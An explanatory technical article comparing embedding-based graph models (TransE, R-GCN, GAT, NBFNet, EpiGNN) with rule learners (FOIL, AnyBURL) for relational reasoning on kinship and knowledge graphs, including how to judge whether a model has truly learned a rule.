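# Rule induction and embedding-based models for relational reasoning: what each can show about learned structure

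## What are the two kinds of model, and what would it mean to learn a rule?

Relational reasoning means working out how two things are related from facts about how they relate to other things. For example, if Ann is Bob's mother and Carl is Ann's brother, combining these facts shows that Carl is Bob's uncle. Two kinds of machine learning model can learn to draw such conclusions from examples. One computes with learned numbers, and the other searches for explicit if-then rules and applies them.

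Ann, Bob and Carl are *entities*, and *mother* and *brother* are *relations*. A *fact* states that one entity stands in a named relation to another: mother(Ann, Bob) stands for "Ann is the mother of Bob", and brother(Carl, Ann) for "Carl is the brother of Ann". A *knowledge graph* is a set of such facts, drawn as labelled arrows between nodes. Here one arrow runs from Carl to Ann and another from Ann to Bob. The conclusion needs one thing more, a *rule*, which is an if-then statement over variables:

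uncle(X, Z) ← brother(X, Y) ∧ mother(Y, Z)

The *head* is to the left of the arrow and the *body* is to the right. Whenever the facts in the body hold for some choice of entities, the fact in the head follows. If X is Carl, Y is Ann and Z is Bob, the head is uncle(Carl, Bob).

This is a *path rule*, because its body is a chain of relations leading from one entity in the head to the other. Path rules can be longer, but Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning with Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, point out that bodies of two relations are enough, since a few short rules with invented names for the intermediate relations can replace a long one. Applying such a rule shortens a path by replacing two neighbouring relations with one. Suppose Bob has a daughter, Dora. The path from Carl to Dora is brother, mother, father. One rule replaces "brother, mother" with uncle,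 and another replaces "uncle, father" with great-uncle. According to Khalid and Schockaert, a set of path rules entails a relation between two entities exactly when some path between them can be reduced to that relation in this way. The steps can be taken in any order. Starting from the other end, "mother, father" becomes grandmother and "brother, grandmother" becomes great-uncle. This gives the same answer but uses different rules, so a learner that has learned only one of these pairs of rules must take the steps in the order those rules allow.

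An *embedding-based model* uses *embeddings*, which are vectors of learned numbers that stand for entities or relations. To predict how Carl is related to Bob, it combines embeddings by arithmetic over the graph and outputs the relation with the highest score, without writing down any rule. A *rule learner* first extracts rules like the one above from its training data, then derives uncle(Carl, Bob) by matching a rule's body against the two facts.

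### Tasks, settings and scores

The question about Carl and Bob is an instance of *relation classification*, which means naming the relation between two given entities in a graph. The most popular benchmark for this task is *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019). Its program generates a random family, picks a relation to ask about, works backwards through a fixed set of kinship rules to find facts that imply it, and turns those facts into a short story. The model receives two names and must choose one of a fixed number of relations. *CLUTRR* doesn't pose the question as a sentence because the wording might give the answer away.

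In *link prediction*, the model is given one entity and a relation, as in uncle(Carl, ?), and ranks all entities as candidates for the missing one. This is useful because large knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) cites an estimate that 75% of the people in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, have no recorded nationality.

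The two most common scores in link prediction are the *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR), which averages one over the rank of the right answer, and *Hits@k*, the share of queries whose right answer ranks in the top k. If the right answers to three queries rank 1, 4 and 20, the MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 ≈ 0.43, Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@10 is 2/3. If the worst answer fell from rank 20 to rank 2,000, the MRR would drop only to about 0.42, whereas the average rank would rise from about 8 to 668. Niu and colleagues prefer the MRR for this reason. Evaluators also filter the ranking by removing other answers the graph already lists as correct. If the graph lists Eve as another child of Ann, a model that ranks Eve above Bob for mother(Ann, ?) has made no mistake, so evaluators remove Eve before counting Bob's rank.

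The difficulty of either task depends on whether the test entities appeared in training. In the *transductive* setting they all did, while in the *inductive* setting the test graph contains new ones. Teru, Denis and Hamilton (2020) explain in *Inductive Relation Prediction by Subgraph Reasoning* why this matters so much when comparing the two kinds of model. A model that stores a vector for each person has none for someone who first appears after training, whereas a rule names no one and so applies unchanged to the new person's family. (They reserve the term "embedding-based" for models with stored entity vectors. The wider sense used above also includes networks that store vectors only for relations, which do not have this limitation.) CLUTRR is inductive by design, since each story has new characters and their names are only placeholders.

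*Systematic generalisation* means solving new cases by combining known rules in ways not seen in training. In one CLUTRR test, the model sees every rule during training but not every combination of rules. In a harder one, it trains on short chains and is tested on longer ones. Chain length is measured in *hops*, with one hop for each relation. In *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a different problem from filling holes in a real knowledge graph, although the data format is identical. Many missing facts in a real graph do not follow from anything, and a good predictor exploits statistical tendencies. Teru and colleagues give the example of a path rule that a person lives where their spouse lives, which is only probably true. Such rules come with a *confidence*, an estimate of how often the rule's head is true when its body is. Das and colleagues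 note that models built for one of these problems tend to do poorly on the other.

### Family trees and the two traditions

Researchers have tested both kinds of model on kinship from the start. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relation words yield 104 questions about these trees, such as "who are Colin's aunts?". He trained a small neural network on 100 of them and held out four. Each person was input as one active unit out of 24, with no information about which people were similar. The network had to form its own description of each person in a layer of six units. It answered all four held-out questions correctly in one run, and three of the four in a second run from different starting weights.

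The other tradition, *inductive logic programming*, came out of logic. It starts from background knowledge and positive and negative examples, and looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, entail every positive example and none of the negative ones. Stephen Muggleton built several of its early systems. Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, introduced another, FOIL, which begins with the head of a rule and adds conditions to the body one at a time until the rule covers no negative examples. He ran FOIL on Hinton's family trees, training on 100 questions and testing on four in each of 20 random splits. FOIL got 78 of 80 test questions right, compared with 7 of 8 for Hinton's model.

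Quinlan presented this as a win for FOIL, but the evidence is weak. If the three errors were scattered at random over the 88 tests, at least one would fall among Hinton's eight about a quarter of the time, and those eight were the same four questions asked twice.

In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton returned to the family task with a method that learns vectors for concepts from examples of the relations between them. They reported better generalisation than any earlier published method. Knowledge graph embeddings such as TransE later applied a similar approach to large graphs. *Graph neural networks* (GNNs) followed, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector from its neighbours' vectors. They include the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), which has a separate weight matrix for each relation, and the graph attention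 network (GAT), which weights neighbours by learned attention. On the logical side, programs such as AnyBURL now mine path rules from whole knowledge graphs, and hybrid methods use a neural network to guide the search for rules.

### Three claims in one sentence

Hinton drew a strong conclusion from his four questions. He wrote that good generalisation shows that the structure the network extracted agrees with the structure people attribute to families. That could mean several things. Somebody who reports that a model "has learned that a mother's brother is an uncle" may mean that the model's answers agree with the rule on the test cases, that its answers obey the rule on every possible input, or that the model contains the rule and uses it to produce the answer. These claims can be called agreement, soundness and mechanism, and each needs its own evidence.

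Accuracy measures how often a model's answers agree with the correct ones, and a model can score well without having learned the rule. Suppose a test set contains "brother, mother" and "brother, father" but no other path that begins with *brother*. A model that answers "uncle" whenever it sees *brother* first will get all of these questions right, but given "brother, sister" it will wrongly call Carl the uncle of his sister's sister. Tests of systematic generalisation use held-out combinations and longer chains to make such shortcuts less likely to succeed, but any test set is finite and may still miss some.

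Ranking scores are even weaker evidence. Given a body of knowledge, a candidate statement may be provable, impossible or open. For example, it is impossible that Bob is Ann's mother, but open whether Ann has a third child. Standard training treats both statements as false because neither is in the graph. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, used a logical reasoner to sort statements into the three classes and checked whether seven embedding models scored provable statements above open ones, and open ones above impossible ones. Good ranking accuracy did not guarantee this order, and no model met all of their criteria. Training against contradictions instead of random absent statements helped, but reduced ranking accuracy somewhat. Their tests used ontologies, which hold general statements about classes, so the numbers may not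 carry over to plain graphs of facts, but ranking scores on those graphs also don't measure whether a model separates impossible statements from open ones.

For soundness there is an exact definition, due in this form to Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*. Write T_r(D) for the facts that rule r derives from a dataset D, and T_N(D) for the facts that network N predicts from it. The rule is sound for the network if

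T_r(D) ⊆ T_N(D) for every dataset D.

So the network must predict uncle(Carl, Bob) whether it receives the two facts alone or among a thousand irrelevant ones, and it must make the corresponding prediction for every other family that satisfies the body. One counterexample refutes soundness, but successful tests alone can't prove it, however many there are. A proof requires an argument about the weights, which is manageable when the network is *monotonic*, meaning that extra input facts can never cancel a prediction. It is then enough to give the network only the facts of the body, once for each way of assigning entities to the variables, and check that it predicts the head each time.

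Agreement without soundness can occur in practice. Morris and colleagues trained R-GCNs on standard benchmarks and could verify that no rule of the kind they considered was sound for these models, although accuracy was often high and sometimes nearly perfect. Not all vector models have this problem. In the experiments of *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025), forcing networks to be monotonic either lowered performance slightly or raised it, and yielded many sound rules. Soundness alone is not enough, however, because every rule is sound for a network that predicts every conceivable fact. The converse property, *completeness*, requires the rules to derive everything that the network predicts.

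A claim about mechanism is a claim about what is inside the model. It does not follow from soundness, because a network that has learned the broader rule "a parent's brother is an uncle" will obey the rule about mothers on every input without containing that rule. In a rule learner, the mechanism can be easy to see. *R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) keeps a table whose entries each map a pair of relations to a single relation, and it answers by looking up pairs and replacing them until one relation remains. But a neural network picks which pair to replace next, so the table only partly determines the answer.

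However, a readable rule list does not always describe how a model makes its predictions. Neural-LP and DRUM are neural models from which one can read off rules after training. Morris and colleagues cite earlier proofs that these rules can derive facts the model does not predict and miss facts that it does. Papers often call a rule list "faithful" if it derives exactly the facts the model predicts, but Mashkova and Hoehndorf use the word for the order of a model's scores, and others use it for embeddings that satisfy a set of axioms.

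A rule that is written down and used can still be wrong. Quinlan gave FOIL four block structures, two of them arches. FOIL found a definition of an arch that classifies all four correctly: B is left of C, B supports A, and B and C do not touch. The definition doesn't require C to support A, because none of the examples had a side that failed to support the top. The rule would therefore accept a pile of blocks that nobody would call an arch.

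For vector models, evidence about mechanism has to come from the weights or the activity of the network. When Hinton looked there, he found that one of his six units separated English from Italian people, another coded a person's generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. A sensible rule about kinship would need these features, and the network had received none of them as input. Yet in all four held-back questions the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, which no kinship rule would do. It had learned partly about families and partly about the resemblance between two particular trees.

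*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives evidence for all three claims about an attention layer trained on answers alone. The layer keeps a state for every pair of entities and passes on only yes-or-no comparisons of counts instead of continuous values. Given the CLUTRR stories as graphs, it answers every story of five to ten relations correctly, and it learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules. On a simpler task, deciding whether one person is an ancestor of another, the trained layer reduces to a finite table. Two finite checks on the weights proved that all 23 layers that had learned this task are correct for inputs of any size. The proofs assume family graphs without cycles and take as given what the layer reads from the text. They are possible because the design removes most of what defines a vector model, so the result does not transfer to an ordinary R-GCN or GAT.

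## How do embedding-based models predict a relation?

Ordinary embedding-based models are large arrays of learned numbers, unlike Mohsenvand's pared-down attention layer, and what the numbers represent depends on the design. In TransE, most of them are the coordinates of particular people or things. In EpiGNN, a network from 2024, many are probabilities that one relation followed by another amounts to a third. A regularity such as "a mother's brother is an uncle" would therefore be stored differently in each design, and in some designs it would not be stored in any single place.

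### One vector per entity: TransE and its successors

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced TransE in 2013, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. The model has one vector for each entity and one for each relation, and it treats a relation as a shift in space. If r(a, b) is true, adding the vector of r to the vector of a should lead close to the vector of b. The score of a statement is the remaining distance with a minus sign:

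f(a, r, b) = −‖a + r − b‖

The letters now stand for vectors, and ‖·‖ is either ordinary length or the sum of the absolute values of the components.

If Carl is at (−0.6, 0.8), Ann at (0.6, 0.8) and Bob at (0.6, −0.8), the shift (1.2, 0) fits brother(Carl, Ann) exactly, and the shift (0, −1.6) fits mother(Ann, Bob). Their sum, (1.2, −1.6), leads from Carl to Bob. If training gives *uncle* that vector, uncle(Carl, Bob) gets the best possible score. In other families, by the triangle inequality, the distance for the uncle fact is then at most the sum of the distances for the two body facts. So TransE could represent this path rule as an equation between relation vectors, uncle = brother + mother, that doesn't depend on any particular person. However, addition ignores order, so the path "mother, brother", which leads from a woman to another of her children, would get the same vector.

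Training needs false statements as well as true ones. If it only rewarded small distances, it could put all entities at one point and make every relation vector zero, and then every statement would score perfectly. Bordes and colleagues therefore pair each training fact with a *negative example*, a corrupted copy in which a random entity replaces either the first or the second entity, but never both. Writing d for the distance and a′ and b′ for the entities of the corrupted copy, the loss is

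L = Σ max(0, γ + d(a + r, b) − d(a′ + r, b′))

where γ is a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and mother(Ann, Bob) has distance 0.3. Against the corrupted statement mother(Ann, Carl) at distance 0.9, the loss is 0.4, and the next training step shortens the first distance and lengthens the second. Once the second exceeds 1.3, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Each entity vector must also have length 1, as the three above do. Otherwise training could lower the loss just by stretching the entity vectors.

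Researchers call this procedure *negative sampling*. It makes standard training treat open statements as false and lower their scores, even when they are true.

Later models kept the scheme and changed the scoring formula. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, set out the main ones side by side:

- DistMult scores Σ a_i r_i b_i, a sum of three-way products. It gives r(a, b) and r(b, a) the same score.
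- ComplEx uses the same product with complex numbers and takes the conjugate of b, so the order of the two entities matters.
- RotatE scores −‖a∘r − b‖, where the vectors are complex, ∘ multiplies them component by component, and every component of r has size 1. A relation thus turns each component of a through an angle.

In RotatE, the uncle rule holds when each rotation angle of *uncle* is the sum of the corresponding angles of *brother* and *mother*. Rotation also suits symmetric relations such as *spouse*, because two half-turns lead back to the starting point. TransE can satisfy both spouse(a, b) and spouse(b, a) exactly only if the shift for *spouse* is zero, which puts a and b at the same point.

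Sun and colleagues also weighted each negative example by the plausibility score the current model gives it, because most random replacements soon become too easy for the model to learn from. This concentrates training on the hard cases, but true facts missing from the graph are likely to be among them.

The relation vectors are only a small part of such a model. For the Freebase subset that Bordes and colleagues used, which has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, TransE has about 0.81 million learned numbers, and 92% of them belong to entities. The entity vectors can encode other kinds of regularity. Teru and colleagues give the example of two basketball players whose vectors both encode a link to the Los Angeles Lakers, from which the model can predict that they are teammates. That prediction need not involve a general relation between *plays for* and *teammate*. When a trained TransE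 model correctly predicts uncle(Carl, Bob), the answer may come from the relation vectors, or training may have put Carl's vector in the right place for other reasons.

### A matrix for each relation: R-GCN

TransE uses the graph only during training. To score uncle(Carl, Bob) afterwards, it looks up three vectors and ignores the facts about Ann. The R-GCN, which Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced, instead computes each entity's vector from its neighbours. In one layer, every node i replaces its vector h_i with

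h_i′ = σ( Σ_r Σ_j (1/c_i,r) W_r h_j + W_0 h_i )

The inner sum runs over the neighbours j that have an arrow of type r pointing to i, after the relation's matrix W_r has transformed each neighbour's vector. The constant c_i,r is typically the number of such neighbours, so if there are two brothers, each one's vector gets a weight of one half. W_0 transforms the node's own old vector, which is then added to the sum. The function σ is nonlinear, here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network also adds a reversed copy of each arrow, with a separate matrix for each reversed relation, so information can flow both ways.

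The update is easy to carry out by hand on the graph with the facts brother(Carl, Ann) and mother(Ann, Bob). To keep it short, leave out the reversed arrows and let W_0 change nothing. The starting vectors are Carl (1, 1), Ann (0, 1) and Bob (1, 0), and the two matrices, with a semicolon between rows, are

W_brother = [0 1; 1 1] and W_mother = [0 −2; 1 1]

Each node has at most one neighbour per relation, so every c is 1. One update gives:

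- Carl has no incoming arrow and stays at (1, 1).
- Ann receives W_brother (1, 1) = (1, 2). Adding her own (0, 1) gives (1, 3).
- Bob receives W_mother (0, 1) = (−2, 1). Adding his own (1, 0) gives (−1, 1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1).

Bob's new vector depends on Ann's old one but not on Carl's, because information travels one hop per layer. In a second layer with the same matrices (a real network would have new ones), Bob receives W_mother (1, 3) = (−6, 4) from Ann, and his vector becomes (0, 5). If the graph lacked the fact about Carl and Ann, Ann's vector would still be (0, 1) after the first layer, and Bob's would end as (0, 2).

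For link prediction, Schlichtkrull and colleagues pass the final vectors to DistMult. If the vector for *uncle* is (1, 1), the score of uncle(Carl, Bob) is 1·1·0 + 1·1·5 = 5 with the brother fact and 2 without it. They train the network with corrupted facts as before, but use a loss for classifying each statement as true or false.

Carl's contribution to Bob's vector is W_mother W_brother (1, 1) = (−4, 3), and the 3 accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. If the network has learned the uncle rule, the rule must be encoded in the combination of the first-layer matrix for *brother*, the second-layer matrix for *mother* and the DistMult vector for *uncle*. Each of these must also work for every other rule that involves its relation. The 5 in Bob's vector is a total, so another neighbour who added 3 to the same component would raise the score just as much, even with no brother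 in the graph. Khalid and Schockaert warn that node vectors in such networks can become "overloaded" in this way, since each gathers information from all the paths that pass through it.

A matrix per relation is also expensive. With 237 relations, their reversed copies and vectors of 100 numbers, one layer would need 474 matrices with 4.74 million numbers in total, and rare relations would have few examples to train theirs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose *basis decomposition*, which builds every matrix from the same small set:

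W_r = Σ_b a_rb V_b

All relations share the basis matrices V_b, and only a short list of mixing coefficients a_rb is specific to each relation r. With five basis matrices, the same layer needs about 52,000 parameters. Frequent relations help to train the matrices that rare ones use. An alternative in the same paper keeps a separate matrix for each relation but allows nonzero entries only in blocks along the diagonal.

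### Learned weights for neighbours: GAT and E-GAT

On two datasets where the labelled entities connect only through hubs with very many neighbours, R-GCN did worse than simpler methods at predicting the types of entities. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspected the fixed constant c and suggested learned attention weights in its place. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, had such a mechanism for graphs without relation labels. It updates node i in three steps:

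e_ij = LeakyReLU( a · [W h_i ‖ W h_j] )

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

h_i′ = σ( Σ_j α_ij W h_j )

The first step multiplies both vectors by the same matrix W, joins the results end to end (‖), and uses a learned vector a to turn them into a single score for how important j is to i. (LeakyReLU is a ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.) The second step, a softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third step takes the weighted sum. The neighbours k include i itself. Several such mechanisms, called heads, usually run in parallel.

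If a node has two neighbours with ratings 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third neighbour with rating 2 lowers the first one's weight to 0.42, although its own rating is still 2. An added fact can therefore weaken the influence of a relevant one.

These formulas do not include the relation on the edge. If Carl were Ann's father instead of her brother, a GAT that started from the same node vectors would compute the same result. That did not matter for the citation networks and protein graphs that Veličković and colleagues used, but a GAT cannot learn kinship unless the labels enter somewhere else.

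In E-GAT they enter on each edge. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, gave each relation a vector r and computed

m_u = Σ α(h_u, h_v, r)

h_u′ = LSTM(m_u, h_u)

The sum runs over the neighbours v of u and the relations r that link them. Here α is a small neural network that takes both node vectors and the relation vector, joined, as input, so the message between the same two people depends on their relation. An LSTM, a unit with learned gates, then controls how much of the node's old vector is kept. After the last layer, the model joins the vectors of the two queried entities and passes them through another small network, which outputs a probability for each relation. The model has no separate matrix for each relation, so a regularity about brothers would have to depend on the vector for *brother* and on the weights of α,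 the LSTM and the output network, which all relations share.

R-GCN can also take this form. In the same experiments, Sinha and colleagues ran a version in which the relation vector supplies the weights for combining a shared set of matrices. This is again basis decomposition, with the coefficients a_rb as the relation's embedding.

GraIL, the network of Teru and colleagues, adds the relation to be predicted to the inputs of its attention. The fact brother(Carl, Ann) can then get a high weight for a question about uncles and a low one for a question about employers. GraIL also replaces the softmax with a gate that sets each weight independently between 0 and 1, so a new neighbour does not automatically reduce the others' weights.

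### Where the first vectors come from

A graph network updates vectors, so it needs initial ones, and these determine whether it can work in the inductive setting. TransE cannot work in that setting because it stores a vector for each entity. *Irreflexive and Hierarchical Relations as Translations* (2013), a forerunner of the TransE paper, states that every node and every label must appear at least once in the training set.

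The original R-GCN has the same limitation, though it is less obvious. Its input for each entity is a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 in that entity's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by this vector selects one column, so the first layer learns a separate column for each entity. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) points out that this layer's input size equals the number of nodes in the graph.

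The update equation doesn't require nodes to start with a vector learned for each entity. In the E-GAT experiments, the nodes start with random vectors, which let the network tell two people apart but carry no information about either. GraIL instead cuts out the part of the graph that lies between the two queried entities and labels each node with its number of steps from the first and from the second. For a question about Carl and Bob, Carl gets (0, 1), Ann gets (1, 1) and Bob gets (1, 0). The labels of the two queried entities are fixed by convention, which is why Carl's second number isn't 2. Any other chain of three people gets the same labels. Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*, fed these distance labels to ordinary R-GCN layers. This made the architecture usable on new entities, whereas Schlichtkrull and colleagues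 could use it only on known ones.

A model with entity vectors can memorise facts about Carl, but an *entity-free* network has nowhere to store them, so whatever it has learned must concern relations and the shape of graphs. This rules out memorising facts about entities as a way to score well without learning a rule, but other ways remain. For example, a network with distance labels could learn that two entities with many short connections between them are probably related somehow, without learning a rule for who is whose uncle.

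GraIL's labels make it slow, because it must extract and process a new subgraph for every candidate answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks* that GraIL would need about a month to score one standard test set, FB15k-237, while their own entity-free network, NBFNet, took four minutes.

### One vector per pair: NBFNet

R-GCN and E-GAT compute a vector for Carl and another for Bob, and compare the two at the end. Bob's vector is the same whether the question is about his uncle or his employer. NBFNet computes a vector for the pair (Carl, Bob), and does so separately for each relation q that a question might ask about. In principle, this vector is a sum over all paths from one entity to the other, and each path contributes a product over its edges:

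h_q(u, v) = ⊕_P [ w_q(e_1) ⊗ w_q(e_2) ⊗ … ⊗ w_q(e_n) ]

Here P ranges over the paths from u to v, e_1 to e_n are the edges of the path, and w_q(e) is the vector of edge e when the question is about q. The symbols ⊕ and ⊗ stand for a generalised sum and product. If they are ordinary addition and multiplication of numbers, the formula gives a weighted count of paths. If ⊕ takes the minimum and ⊗ adds edge lengths, it gives the length of the shortest path.

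Listing all paths is hopeless in a large graph. A chain of ten hops with two parallel arrows at each hop has only 20 arrows but 1,024 paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, avoids the listing by working outwards from u one hop at a time. At the start, u has the value 1 and every other node 0. At each step, every node adds up what comes in along its arrows:

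h^(t)(u, v) = ⊕_(x, r, v) [ h^(t−1)(u, x) ⊗ w_q(x, r, v) ] ⊕ h^(0)(u, v)

Suppose the graph also contains the facts that Carl is the son of Gina and that Gina is Bob's grandmother. After one step from Carl, Ann's value is w(brother) and Gina's is w(son). After two steps, Bob's value is w(brother) ⊗ w(mother) ⊕ w(son) ⊗ w(grandmother), with one term for each path. The same run produces a value for every other entity in the graph, which is why NBFNet is much faster than GraIL. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) describes this kind of computation as message passing in which all node vectors depend on the chosen source.

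NBFNet replaces the fixed operations with learned ones. Carl starts with a vector for the relation in question, and all other entities start with zeros. The product becomes a shift, a scaling or a rotation, as in TransE, DistMult and RotatE, but applied to vectors that represent pairs of entities. The sum becomes a choice of sum, mean, maximum or a learned mixture, followed by a linear map and a nonlinear function. Edge vectors depend on the relation in question and differ from layer to layer. The differences between layers let the network distinguish the order of relations, which shifts and rotations ignore. With only one vector each for *father* and *mother*, those operations would give a person's father's mother and mother's father the same representation. During training, Zhu and colleagues also remove edges that directly join the two queried entities, so that the network has to find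 longer routes to the answer.

For questions about uncles, then, the rule could be encoded in the first-layer vector for *brother* and the second-layer vector for *mother*. This is close to a path rule with a weight. Zhu and colleagues show that Neural-LP and DRUM, two models from which one can read off rules, are special cases of the same recursion in which edge weights are single numbers, combined by ordinary sums and products. NBFNet also has far fewer learned parameters than a model with entity vectors, with 3 million on FB15k-237 against 30 million for the version of TransE that Zhu and colleagues compare it with.

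Zhu and colleagues also extract explanations by measuring how strongly each path affects a prediction. For the prediction that the comedian Oliver Hardy was American, the strongest path went through an American impersonator of his. Adding up separate measurements for single edges shows approximately which paths mattered for one answer in one graph. It does not show that the network applies "people share the nationality of their impersonators" everywhere. The path formula also doesn't describe NBFNet exactly, because the learned nonlinear functions break the algebra that makes the step-by-step method equal to the sum over paths. Zhu and colleagues have no guarantee on how far the two diverge. Anil and colleagues add that the vector for a pair can depend on nodes that lie on no path between its two entities. One reason is that NBFNet includes reversed edges, so a message can go from Ann to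 a friend of hers and back before it reaches Bob.

### Edge Transformer and EpiGNN

NBFNet fixes one entity and keeps a vector for its relation to each of the others. The Edge Transformer, which Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, designed, keeps a vector x_ij for every ordered pair of entities in the graph. Pairs that a fact connects start with the vector of their relation, and the others with a vector for "no label". Each layer then updates the pair (i, j) by going through every possible intermediate entity l:

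a_ij = W_o Σ_l α_ilj (V_1 x_il ∘ V_2 x_lj)

The weight α_ilj comes from a softmax over l that compares x_il with x_lj. For Carl and Bob, the term with l = Ann multiplies a vector that represents how Carl relates to Ann by one that represents how Ann relates to Bob. Bergen and colleagues modelled this *triangular attention* on the way a logic program applies a rule with two facts in its body, by finding a Y that satisfies both. They argue that such patterns are harder to learn in an ordinary transformer, because the vector for Carl would have to record both which relations he has and with whom.

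Because the state covers all pairs, the model can combine the facts along a chain in any order, but the state grows quickly with the number of entities. A story with 20 people has 400 pairs and 8,000 triangles, which is manageable, whereas the 14,541 entities of FB15k-237 make more than 200 million pairs. The way any two relations combine would have to be encoded in the matrices W_o, V_1 and V_2, the attention weights and the feed-forward layer that follows, none of which is specific to a particular relation.

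EpiGNN, the network of Khalid and Schockaert, returns to one fixed entity and restricts what the vectors may contain. The vector of an entity is a probability distribution over n possible relations to the fixed entity. Carl himself starts as (1, 0, …, 0), where the first position stands for "identical", and everybody else starts with equal probabilities, meaning that nothing is known yet. Each relation in the graph also has a distribution over the same n possibilities. When a fact r(f, e) passes a message from f to e, the network computes

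φ(f, r) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i r_j a_ij

where a_ij is a learned distribution that states what relation i followed by relation j amounts to. Together, the a_ij make up a composition table with probabilities as entries.

When several messages arrive at one entity, EpiGNN multiplies them component by component or takes the minimum, then rescales the result to sum to 1. In the example of Carl and Bob, if we pretend for simplicity that the n possibilities are ordinary kinship terms, the path through Ann gives *uncle* probability 1. The path through Gina shows only that Carl is a son of Bob's grandmother, so it gives *uncle* and *father* 0.5 each. Multiplying and rescaling gives *uncle* 1 and *father* 0, because the path through Ann rules out *father*. Adding the two, as R-GCN would, and rescaling leaves *father* at 0.25.

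Like NBFNet, this procedure works through a chain from one end only, so on the path from Carl to Dora it has to go through *uncle*. Khalid and Schockaert therefore run the network again from the other end, with the same table, and combine the two results at each entity on a shortest path between the pair. This adds the route through *grandmother* but still doesn't cover every order of combining the relations in a long chain.

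EpiGNN also creates negative examples by replacing the relation and keeping both entities, whereas TransE and NBFNet replace an entity, as suits link prediction. Training EpiGNN therefore contrasts uncle(Carl, Bob) with father(Carl, Bob), which matches the task of relation classification.

Of these designs, EpiGNN has the most obvious place for the uncle rule, namely one entry in the table. But the n possibilities are abstract components learned in training, not kinship terms, and *brother* may be a mixture of several of them. The full model also runs many small tables side by side and adds up their losses. To find out whether a trained EpiGNN contains the rule, one would have to read the table together with the vectors for *brother*, *mother* and *uncle*.

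## How do rule learners find rules and use them?

In a rule learner, the uncle rule is a single readable line, but it is hard to find among all the other possible rules. FB15k-237, the Freebase test set mentioned above, has 237 relations. A path can follow each relation forwards or backwards, so each step of a rule body has 474 options. That makes about 225,000 possible bodies with two steps and 106 million with three, and each can be paired with any of the 237 heads.

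Programs such as AnyBURL take candidate rules from paths in the data and count how often each rule is right. Neural-LP and related models give each candidate rule a weight and adjust the weights gradually, as in training a neural network. R5 treats shortening a path as a game and learns which moves lead to the right answer.

### Searching and counting

AnyBURL, which Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, starts from a single known fact. Suppose the graph lists uncle(Carl, Bob). The program walks at random through the graph from one of the two people. From Carl it may reach Ann and then Bob, which closes a loop with the fact it started from. It writes this down as a rule without variables:

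uncle(Carl, Bob) ← brother(Carl, Ann) ∧ mother(Ann, Bob)

The rule predicts only what the graph already contains, so AnyBURL replaces its names with variables. Replacing all three names gives the uncle rule. Keeping Bob gives uncle(X, Bob) ← brother(X, Y) ∧ mother(Y, Bob), which covers only Bob's uncles, and keeping Carl gives a rule that covers only Carl's nephews and nieces. An entity's name inside a rule is called a *constant*.

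Many walks that never return to the starting fact are also useful. In an example from Meilicke and colleagues, Ed speaks Dutch and is married to Lisa, who was born in Amsterdam. From this path, AnyBURL can form the rule that anyone married to a person born in Amsterdam speaks Dutch. Meilicke and colleagues argue that nearly every useful generalisation of a path has one of a few fixed forms, so AnyBURL fills in these forms directly instead of working through all the partial generalisations in between.

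Next it scores each rule by its confidence. Suppose the body of the uncle rule holds for 40 pairs of people in the training graph, and the graph lists 30 of these pairs under *uncle*. The standard confidence is 30/40 = 0.75. AnyBURL adds a constant, 5 by default, to the denominator:

30 / (40 + 5) ≈ 0.67

The constant mainly lowers the confidence of rules with little evidence. A rule that is right in 3 cases out of 4 also has a standard confidence of 0.75, but its smoothed value is 3/9 ≈ 0.33. For a rule that is right in 3,000 cases out of 4,000, the smoothed value is 0.749, almost the same as the standard confidence.

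The uncle rule has no exceptions, so the ten missing pairs in this example must be gaps in the graph. Its confidence of 0.75 measures how complete the graph's record of uncles is, not how reliable the rule is. For the rule that people live where their spouses live, both exceptions and gaps lower the confidence, and we can't tell from the counts which is which.

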